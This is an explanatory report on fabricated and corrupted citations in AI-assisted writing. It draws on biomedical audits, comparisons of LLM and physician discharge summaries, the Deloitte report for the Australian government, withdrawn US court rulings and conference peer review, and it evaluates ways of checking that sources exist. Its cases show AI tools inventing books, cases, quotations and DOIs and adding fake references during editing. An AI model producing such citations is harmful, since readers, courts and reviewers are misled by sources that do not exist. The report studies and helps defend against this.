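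Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found a similar rise in an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. When the team checked its automated system, 91% of the references the system had flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated.

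Topaz and colleagues' figures for late 2025 imply that about 0.013% of the references they checked were fabricated, roughly a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists limits of the Topaz audit that probably explain much of the gap. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, the database's number for each article. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried a false one. The team also did not measure how many fabricated references its system missed. The audit is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total.

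It could not establish the cause either. The possible causes Topaz and colleagues mention are careless use of AI, changes in which journals the database covers, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts.

A paper with fabricated references usually has only a few. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks three of forty references will usually miss a single fake.

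In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described nearly publishing a reference to a paper that did not exist. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, knowing that chatbots invent references, had checked every one. Topaz still missed a fake reference that the chatbot had added, and the journal's editor queried it. Before LLMs, authors were unlikely to unknowingly cite a nonexistent paper unless they copied the reference from someone else.

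### The same document, drafted twice

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because a doctor and an LLM can each summarise the same patient's stay. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco, each summarised by both a physician and GPT-4 Turbo. Physicians who did not know which summary was which compared both with the patient's notes.

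| Average errors per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The model left out twice as much as the doctors did, but the difference in hallucinations could be chance. Some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true, because a doctor can know things about a patient that never reached the notes. On average, the model's errors were about as harmful as the doctors'. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by doctors, could have caused permanent harm, and ten of the eleven were omissions.

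*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and also found GPT-4o's less complete. They averaged 124 words, against 204 for the physicians'. Raters scored the two versions about equally for correctness and reported no hallucinations. But the raters did not have the patients' full records, so they could do only internal checks. A plausible invention would have looked correct to them, so their report is weak evidence that there were no hallucinations.

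Smaller comparisons had mixed results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the LLM's scored 4.52. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters flagged 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. One AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease, but according to the record, the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose.

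GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may leave out less. In the hospital systems, the model also summarised notes it was given and didn't have to provide references, so these studies are evidence about omissions and inaccuracies but not citations.

### What is new and what is not

People garble references too. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained an error. Of the 141 real references that GPT-4o gave Linardon and colleagues, 45% contained at least one error, most often in the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier. When the model attached a DOI to an invented reference, the DOI usually led to a real but unrelated paper, so a reviewer who only tests whether the link works would accept the invented reference.

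There is no human baseline for unsourced claims. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the 46 studies they reviewed counted the places where an author should have cited a source but didn't.

| Error | In human work | In AI drafts | New, old or more frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Known, apparently rare | Common when models write from memory | Much more frequent, and now easy to submit unknowingly |
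| Corrupted citation | About one reference in four has some error | 45% of GPT-4o's real references | Old, probably more frequent |
| Altered or invented quotation | No count | No count | Unknown |
| Misstated source | About one claim in six | Common, but measured differently | Old and seldom checked |
| Unsourced claim | No count | Easy to produce, no comparable count | Unknown |
| Omission | 0.86 per discharge summary | 1.75 with GPT-4 Turbo | Old, more frequent in that comparison |

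Schneier and Sanders' call for new safeguards is most persuasive for fabricated citations, which reviewers once had little reason to look for, and much less persuasive for misstated sources. Reviewers could have caught misstated sources in 1985 by reading the cited passages, and the steady error rate since then suggests that few were doing so.

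## Why do existing reviews let these errors through?

A false reference can get through a review in three ways, each with a different remedy. The review may have no step that would catch it, because the checklist asks for a tidy reference list and nobody has the job of looking up the works. The team then has to add that step. If the step exists but someone skips it, the team has to enforce it or make it easier. If a reviewer does everything the procedure requires and still overlooks the error, the team needs a different way of checking.

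The type of error suggests why reviewers missed it. A search for an invented book should find nothing, so if a fabricated citation reaches publication, probably nobody looked it up. A misstated source can get through review much more easily, because a reviewer can open the right paper, skim it and fail to notice that it covers only breast cancer.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

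In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long.

Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the Deloitte report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book and thought the title sounded preposterous. He knew the field well enough to become suspicious without a database, but few reviewers do.

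A journalist then sent the department two lists of errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, forwarded the first to Deloitte on 22 August, in an email released as Rishniw (2025), *Urgent response requested*. The second followed five days later. Between them, they covered four of the six kinds of error that LLMs make:

| In Deloitte's report | What the journalist found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
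| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford | Crawford confirmed that neither exists | Fabricated citation |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | No sign that it exists | Fabricated citation |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | A real article with a different title | Corrupted citation |
| The same article, cited to justify design principles for the computer system | It argues against excessive conditions on welfare | Misstated source |
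| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order in the *Amato* case | The order has no such words and no such paragraphs | Invented quotation |
| A case number for *Amato*, given in three places | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case | Corrupted citation |

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the footnotes before the report came out. Its *TCF Assurance Review* file (2025), released under freedom of information law, includes an email that staff sent Deloitte on 1 July, three days before the deadline. The email lists twelve problems with the footnotes and layout, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Someone had evidently clicked on the links, but clicking links can't expose an invented book that has no web address, and none of the four works in the journalist's first list had one.

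The email describes the list as initial, so staff may have raised other problems later. But its timetable allowed the department one more day for comments and Deloitte a day to handle edits and formatting and remove the draft watermark, with no time set aside for looking up sources. At least in that final week, the department's review seems to have had no step that would have caught the invented books.

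The department also had little reason to suspect the references, because it had agreed only to the use of AI for analysing computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance that its team had also used AI for "publishing related tasks" shortly before delivering the report. The team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. Rishniw objected that nobody had told the department that AI had caused the errors.

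Deloitte's staff had asked the tool to complete the citations as well as format them, and a model can fill in missing details by guessing. A reviewer who saw this as clerical work might reasonably give it less attention than the analysis. A later audit in the department's file lists one of the invented Crawford books next to a real work that Crawford wrote with two colleagues, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws". The tool may have expanded a short note about the real work into the invented reference, although Deloitte could also have chosen the real work afterwards as a replacement.

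Deloitte gave two different explanations for why its own review missed errors. Its letter to the Department of Finance said that staff had received training on the importance of checking all AI output against source materials, and that they had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but had not found them all. This suggests that the reviewers did the check and overlooked some errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, told the employment department in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion", which suggests that someone skipped a step. Neither letter identifies the reviewers, the footnotes they checked or the sources they opened, if any.

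Gorton's explanation is probably more reliable. By October, Deloitte had completed a second review of the report under its Chief Risk Officer, so Gorton had more information. The September letter also argued that the errors did not have a serious enough effect to count as a significant event under the contract, which gave Deloitte a reason to present its review as basically sound. But Gorton may have been referring partly to Deloitte's breach of its own policy on telling clients about AI use, which Deloitte had acknowledged, according to Rishniw.

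The errors also suggest that someone skipped a step. The report cited one of the invented books on five pages, and anyone who opened the *Amato* order would have seen that it had no paragraph 25. Most likely, someone read the AI's output, fixed whatever looked wrong and never compared the rest with the sources. That person may well have believed the review was complete.

Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee, just over A$97,000. By December 2025, the government was reviewing whether the firm should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

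The later audit in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' file checked the references one by one. It labelled 13 of the first 45 entries "review required". For four of those, the auditor noted that they could not find the source. Others have wrong details, such as the wrong parliamentary committee or two authors with their first names swapped. The notes on these entries cover only whether each source exists and whether its details are right, so an audit of this kind would have caught the false title of Carney's article but not the misuse of its argument.

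### Court rulings and a health department policy

Two US federal judges withdrew AI-assisted rulings in July 2025. Both later explained what happened in letters meant for Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion containing several errors in a securities case against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. It misquoted the defendants, quoted words that did not appear in the earlier decisions it cited, and said judges had denied motions to dismiss that they had in fact granted (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*). The defendants' lawyers found the errors. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the school.

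Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation, then replaced it three days later when the defendants asked for corrections. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity to compile public information from the case file.

Both judges gave the same explanation in their letters, in some places in the same words. They wrote that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but that in each case someone had filed an early draft before that review took place. If the letters are accurate, review was clearly skipped in both cases, but the letters are the judges' own accounts of mistakes in their offices.

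The letters also can't show that the normal review would have worked, because neither draft went through it. Software that looks up citations might flag a case that doesn't exist. But Neals's opinion misstated the outcomes of some real decisions or misquoted them, and someone would probably have had to read those decisions to notice.

Judge Neals put a verbal ban on AI into writing and strengthened the office's review process. Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft.

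Wingate's printouts are a more promising remedy than Neals's written ban. Neals's intern had already ignored two bans, and a written one still depends on people obeying it or admitting that they haven't. Requiring a printout exposes invented cases whether a person or an AI wrote the draft, because nobody can print a case from Westlaw that isn't there. The printout doesn't prove that anyone has read the case, but it gives the second clerk and the judge a copy.

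A 2026 ruling on the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to classify. In June, HHS published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required applicants to promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. They also cited several studies on the subject. Two counties and two nonprofits sued over the new policy.

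Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on the plaintiffs' request for an injunction in August, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Cooper wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist and others appeared not to support the claims attached to them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration filed with the plaintiffs' motion, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

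Cooper temporarily barred HHS from carrying out the policy, but the citations were a small part of the reasoning. Cooper also thought that several requirements were probably too vague and that HHS had not justified them. The ruling was preliminary, HHS had offered little evidence in response, and Cooper did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. HHS did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Education Week (2026).

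The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not describe how HHS had reviewed the notices. Officials may have had no procedure for checking references, or they may have had one and skipped it or followed it badly. The citations alone suggest only that nobody successfully looked up all seven articles, which would not have taken long.

In all four cases, someone outside the organisation found the errors. In the three US cases, the other people involved in a lawsuit had a strong reason to look for them. These cases can't show how often reviews fail, because the public rarely hears about it when an office catches a false citation before publication.

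### Whose job is it to check?

Peer review fails in a similar way on a larger scale. Most of the hallucinated citations that Zhao and colleagues found in biology preprints were still there when journals published the papers. Hallucinated citations have also passed review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *GhostCite* surveyed academics to find out why. Of the 94 who gave valid responses, 30 answered questions about their work as reviewers. Among those 30, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones.

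The 76.7% figure represents just 23 people. Even if respondents had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The researchers advertised the survey on social media and emailed 300 people from conference committees and author lists, so people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The figures are also self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the true share of reviewers who don't check thoroughly could be higher.

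Most respondents don't seem to think that checking citations is a reviewer's duty. When asked who was mainly responsible for the accuracy of citations, 91.5% chose authors and 3.2% chose reviewers. The result is therefore weak evidence that reviewers neglect what they see as their duty.

Authors often don't check references either. *GhostCite* found that 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among those who used AI, 17.3% cited papers an AI had suggested without reading them. If they came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents said they would either ignore it or verify it privately.

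Deloitte's relationship with its client looks much the same. Rishniw wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" when it commissioned the work. Staff who expect that from a consultant can feel justified in checking only the links and page numbers. At Deloitte, whoever completed the citations may have expected a colleague to catch any errors. Adding another reviewer helps only if someone tells them which checks to do. Otherwise, two people can each sign off assuming the other has opened the sources.

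Reviewers have a practical reason to leave checking references to authors. *GhostCite* calls it unrealistic to expect a reviewer to verify the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper. Its team of 16 needed about a month to check 2,530 references by hand, but those were the difficult ones that software had failed to match. Most references should take much less time.

### When reviewers look and still miss the error

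Some reviewers check the draft and still miss its errors. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and summarised in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the doctors corrected them before "sending" the replies.

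On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors described the drafts as trustworthy, and 75% described them as safe to use.

Reviewing and editing the drafts was the doctors' task, so skipped reviews don't explain the missed errors. The result is still weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because the summary mentions no comparison group that edited replies written by people. The doctors might have missed just as many errors in a colleague's draft. The drafts were medical messages rather than cited reports, so the experiment is evidence about false or incomplete statements but not about false references. With 20 doctors and four faulty drafts, the exact miss rate is also uncertain.

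Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials at working hospitals and clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But a doctor can shorten a reply and make it friendlier without noticing that the advice is wrong. Some of the editing may have been cutting, since the drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies.

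Fluent writing may be one reason reviewers check less carefully. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether writing style still indicates quality, using 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

To identify papers written with AI help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the two versions, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They scored the writing's complexity with a standard readability formula, in which longer sentences and longer words count as more complex. Their rough measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

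More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared with other measures of complexity and with promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

An editor who uses impressive prose to decide which submissions deserve attention will therefore choose badly when many authors have used AI. But the study doesn't show that good prose fools reviewers who read the whole paper. The ICLR reviewers gave lower scores to the AI-assisted papers with more complex writing, so they generally don't seem to have been fooled.

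The study has other limits. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity rather than polish, and they did not check whether the papers' citations were accurate. They could not establish that AI use caused the reversal, and their method would miss authors who had heavily edited the AI's text. Their data also predate the current generation of models. The study is good evidence against using style as a shortcut, but it can't explain why a particular false footnote got through.

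Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on writing style will rely more on the reputation of authors and their institutions. Deloitte's report would have easily passed a check based on reputation, because Deloitte is one of the world's best-known consulting firms.

### Would better compliance be enough?

Deloitte trained its staff to check AI output against the sources, and both judges' offices had a review process that the faulty rulings never went through. So one could argue that organisations don't need new checklists and should just enforce the procedures they already have.

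For fabricated citations, this is mostly right. If Deloitte's staff had looked up every reference, they would have found that the Crawford books didn't exist. An organisation that already requires this check will probably gain more by enforcing it than by writing another policy.

Vague rules are harder to enforce. A rule to review AI output against its sources doesn't specify who should do it, whether they must check every reference, or how a manager would know that they had. Someone could read the footnotes, correct a few and honestly report that the review was done. That mistake is much harder to make with Wingate's printouts, because anyone can see whether a case is missing from the pile. Better compliance depends partly on designing a step that people can't mistakenly believe they have completed.

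The timing of a check also matters. Deloitte's team used AI on the citations just before delivering the report. If someone asks an AI tool to tidy the references after a reviewer has checked them, the check no longer covers what is on the page. An organisation could follow its procedure exactly and still cite a book that doesn't exist, unless the procedure requires a check after the last AI edit.

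The Australian department's staff found broken links and stray page numbers, which seem to be what they were looking for. Most academics in the survey believe that checking references is the author's job. Reminding either group to follow the existing procedure would change little, because the procedure is missing a step.

The compliance argument is harder to apply to Biro and colleagues' experiment, in which doctors were asked to correct the drafts and still missed most of the errors. Telling them to review every draft would not help, because they already had. They might do better with a more specific instruction, such as to compare each medical statement with the patient's record, but the experiment didn't test one.

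Thorough checking also takes time, often the time people hoped to save by using AI. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Doctors could then lose time by checking drafts thoroughly and save time by skimming them.

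AI can also increase the amount of work to review. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who started using LLMs went on to post 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers who didn't. The study can't prove that AI caused the whole increase, but journals that receive more papers will need more reviewers or have less time for each paper. A manager who tells staff to check everything without giving them more time should expect some to skip the check again. Checking that a source exists is the easiest part to insist on, because it usually takes much less time than reading the source.

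## What does checking that every source exists catch?

An existence check confirms that a cited work exists and that the author, title, date, venue and identifier all belong to it. A reviewer can do this without reading the work or knowing the subject. It still takes several steps, because an LLM can get some parts of a reference right and invent the rest.

### The steps

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine an AI-generated reference to an article that doesn't exist. The reference attributes a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider has published research on such interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume.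 The DOI begins like the journal's real ones but doesn't lead to any article.

A reliable check goes through these steps:

1. Search for the full title in a scholarly or legal database, and then on the web if the database has nothing.
2. Compare the authors, date and venue in the reference with the record that turns up. They must all match that one record.
3. Open the DOI, link or case number and confirm that it leads to the same work.
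4. Pass anything that fails a step to a person, who can look through the cited journal's own archive.

The *Nature* reporters used a similar procedure for their checks, with "unable to check" as a possible result. A reviewer who can't get into the archive of a small regional journal has neither confirmed the article nor shown it to be fake, and should record that in the file.

The second and third steps matter most for corrupted citations. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had independently verified the references ChatGPT suggested, and that this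 one had slipped in during drafting. As with Deloitte's report, a check covers only the references in the draft at the time.

### Why the shortcuts fail

A reviewer in a hurry may do only one of these steps, or judge the reference by eye. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 false citations from 53 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Each paper had three to five expert reviewers, who missed the false citations. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and having its staff check what the software flagged. Ansari sorted the citations by their most obvious fault.

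| Type | Number | Example | Shortcut it defeats | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | The title sounds right | No record has this title |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | Real power-system researchers, with a title they didn't write | The names are familiar | The details don't match one record |
| Working identifier for another paper | 4 | An arXiv number that opens a paper by other people | The link works | The page and the reference differ |
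| Unfinished placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | None | Reading the reference |
| Plausible title, classed separately | 1 | An article on GPT-2 that seems to be by a known researcher | The title sounds right | No record has this title |

More citations have misleading links than the table shows. Ansari gave each citation a second code for another feature, and 29 received the code for an identifier that belongs to a different work. Adding the 4 in the table gives 33 such citations. Someone who only clicked on links, as the Australian department's staff seem to have done, might have approved a third of the list.

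A familiar title doesn't make a citation more reliable. One NeurIPS paper cited "MuSR", a real paper on testing how models reason, but left out two of its authors, added someone who hadn't worked on it, and named the wrong conference. A title search finds the paper but misses these errors, which show up only when a reviewer compares the cited authors and conference with the paper's record.

Even a title search can mislead a reviewer, because an invented reference may also appear in somebody else's reference list. Ansari found one of the invented references, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", in an early version of another preprint, and it was corrected in a later version. Ansari thinks a model learned the false reference from its training data, though a person could also have copied it from the preprint. Reviewers should therefore accept only a record of the work itself as confirmation that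 it exists.

Ansari argues that these citations got through because they combine several kinds of deception, and reports that all 100 did so. But every citation received two codes, so that result follows from the method. A simpler explanation is that the reviewers probably didn't read the reference lists, since the two placeholders would not have deceived anyone who read "Firstname Lastname". This fits the *GhostCite* survey, in which most reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

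The proportions are also rough. Ansari classified the citations alone, and the line between an invented citation and a mixed one can be hard to draw. The sample comes from one conference and contains only errors that GPTZero's tool could find, so it excludes real papers cited for claims they don't support. Ansari did not run the recommended checks on the 100 citations to see how many each would catch.

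### How well does software do it?

Software can do the first three steps for a whole reference list. Most of these tools look up each reference in databases such as Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and flag mismatches. Their main problem is that they also flag genuine references.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested several checkers on 2,889 correct and 467 false references from real manuscripts. They counted a reference as false if any main detail was wrong, so the false ones include corrupted citations. Their own system searches the web first, then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar if the web search is inconclusive. The last column below applies each checker's false-alarm rate to a list of 40 references, one of them fake.

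| Checker | False references caught | Correct references flagged | Expected false alarms in a list of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' system | 95% | 5% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 10 |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 18 |

With the best of these checkers, a reviewer would usually have to look up three references by hand instead of 40, but with the worst, they would have to look up about half the list and might still miss the fake one.

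General-purpose models were also erratic. Shi and colleagues made a second test set by altering clean database entries. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in that set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of them. Looking into the poor results, the researchers found that models did not reliably run a search even when told to. A team that asks a chatbot to check its references should therefore ask for the record it found for each one, and open a few of those records.

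GPTZero flagged 47% of correct references in the CiteAudit test, which seems inconsistent with its performance elsewhere. According to Naddaf and Quill, it screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and flagged 9,000 (about 1.3%) for people to check. A tool that flagged 47% of correct references would have flagged over 300,000. The references in the CiteAudit test may have been messier, or GPTZero may have passed on only the most suspicious ones at ICLR. Shi and colleagues were also comparing other products with a system they built. Their ranking may well be right, but the exact rates probably won't apply to other documents.

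False alarms have fairly ordinary causes. ICLR (2026) reports that the system it used had a "significant false positive rate" and would flag a foreign-language paper if the authors had translated its title into English. Naddaf and Quill and their colleagues at *Nature* screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference seemed not to exist, but in 22 the references were genuine, and 13 remained unclear. Genuine references can be flagged because a journal formats them in a way the software can't read, because they have no DOI, or because a database doesn't match the publisher's own page. Some of the unclear cases involved regional journals in languages other than English. A team that treats every flag as proof of fabrication will therefore wrongly accuse some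 of its authors, most likely those who cite less widely indexed work.

Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran a smaller test with a similar lesson. Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers, and put them through an automated checker. It matched 93, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other 7 as suspicious, but all 7 were real. In one, the title "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen".

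The absence of fakes is probably due to how such tools work. Tay explains that they typically label each paper they retrieve, have a model write an answer using those labels, and then use ordinary code to reject any label that isn't on the list. The code therefore checks for fake sources before anyone sees the draft, but a fake paper that got into the database would pass.

Rao and colleagues built a link checker for web citations, based on the Wayback Machine test they had used to identify invented links. When they let three models use it while answering 435 questions, the share of links in the answers that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

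These results leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the checker couldn't classify, usually because of paywalls, timeouts or sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for all the unclassified links, the checker missed dead links amounting to another 1% to 2% of the total, which is more than it reported. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, improved much less with the tool because it kept generating addresses that the checker had already flagged. The checker also tests only whether an address opens, so a link to an unrelated paper passes.

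Software is therefore best at picking out which references a person should look up. ICLR's area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, looked at the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. This was a lot of work for about 1,000 manuscripts, but far less than checking 700,000 citations by hand.

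Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, also looks for fake references, using the plagiarism detector the journal already had. The software compares a paper's reference list with published ones. Johnston looks for references that match oddly or only in part, then checks those by hand. In January 2026, Johnston rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions for fake references, according to Naddaf and Quill.

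### Rules that require the check

Lawyers in US federal courts already certify something close to this. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in law. In June 2026, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal court in Mississippi rejected the argument that a fake case does no harm if real cases support the same point (EDRM, *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out*, 2026). The court quoted an earlier ruling that called such a match "a stroke of pure luck". Reviewers should likewise not accept a fake reference because the claim it supports is true.

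UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes checking the other side's citations as a professional obligation as well as good strategy. Receiving a brief late doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking its citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on three lawyers whose brief contained AI-invented authorities. The local counsel had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

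A warning doesn't guarantee that the next draft will be clean. In a Nevada case, a local lawyer named Guinasso and lawyers from the campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) represented a woman suing several brothels. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), which is openly hostile to the group, quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's order at length. Guinasso had used AI on a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. One of the defendants replied with a list of problems, including nonexistent sources, quotations that didn't appear in the cited cases, and cases that didn't support the argument.

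The plaintiff's lawyers called these complaints quibbling, and their next brief contained misquotations too. After the defendant pointed those out, the lawyers filed corrected versions of both documents, but the corrected motion still contained AI hallucinations. Gordon struck the filings and refused to reconsider the ruling.

The defendant in this case had already supplied a list of errors, so nobody needed a better detector. Guinasso and an NCOSE lawyer, Hirsch, both said that NCOSE's attorneys were supposed to double-check Guinasso's citations. Six of those attorneys were on the case and had been asked to review the draft reply, but Hirsch told the judge that they had not read the defendant's list. Hirsch then drafted the corrected versions. One named person should have looked up every citation in the corrected motion, including the ones nobody had complained about.

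Other lawyers have repeated the error after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026. The lawyer had promised not to cite made-up cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence.

A recent plateau in court decisions on AI-invented material is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that sanctions reduce the number of false citations overall. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of these decisions, which had more than 1,400 entries by the time of the Scientific American article. He said that new entries had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter after growing rapidly until autumn 2025. If lawyers are using AI more each year, a steady count could mean that they are checking more carefully. But the database includes only cases in which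 a court dealt with the problem in a decision, so fakes that nobody noticed are missing. Decisions also come well after the filings; the brief in the Law360 case dated from the year before the sanctions.

### Conferences and arXiv

AI conferences have moved from asking authors to check their references to rejecting papers by authors who don't. The guidelines for one NeurIPS 2026 track make authors responsible for verifying citations. ICLR rejected every paper in which people confirmed a hallucinated reference, though its chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers that was. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, went further and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

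The way ACL found those papers is good evidence that checking whether sources exist should be a separate step. Its reviewers had noticed many non-existent references earlier, and those papers were rejected then. The organisers found the other 100 or so only in the final checks before publication, when they used an automated system and had senior people confirm each flag. They say they could use the system then because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. An organisation that handles confidential drafts may face the same obstacle and need a checker that runs on its own computers.

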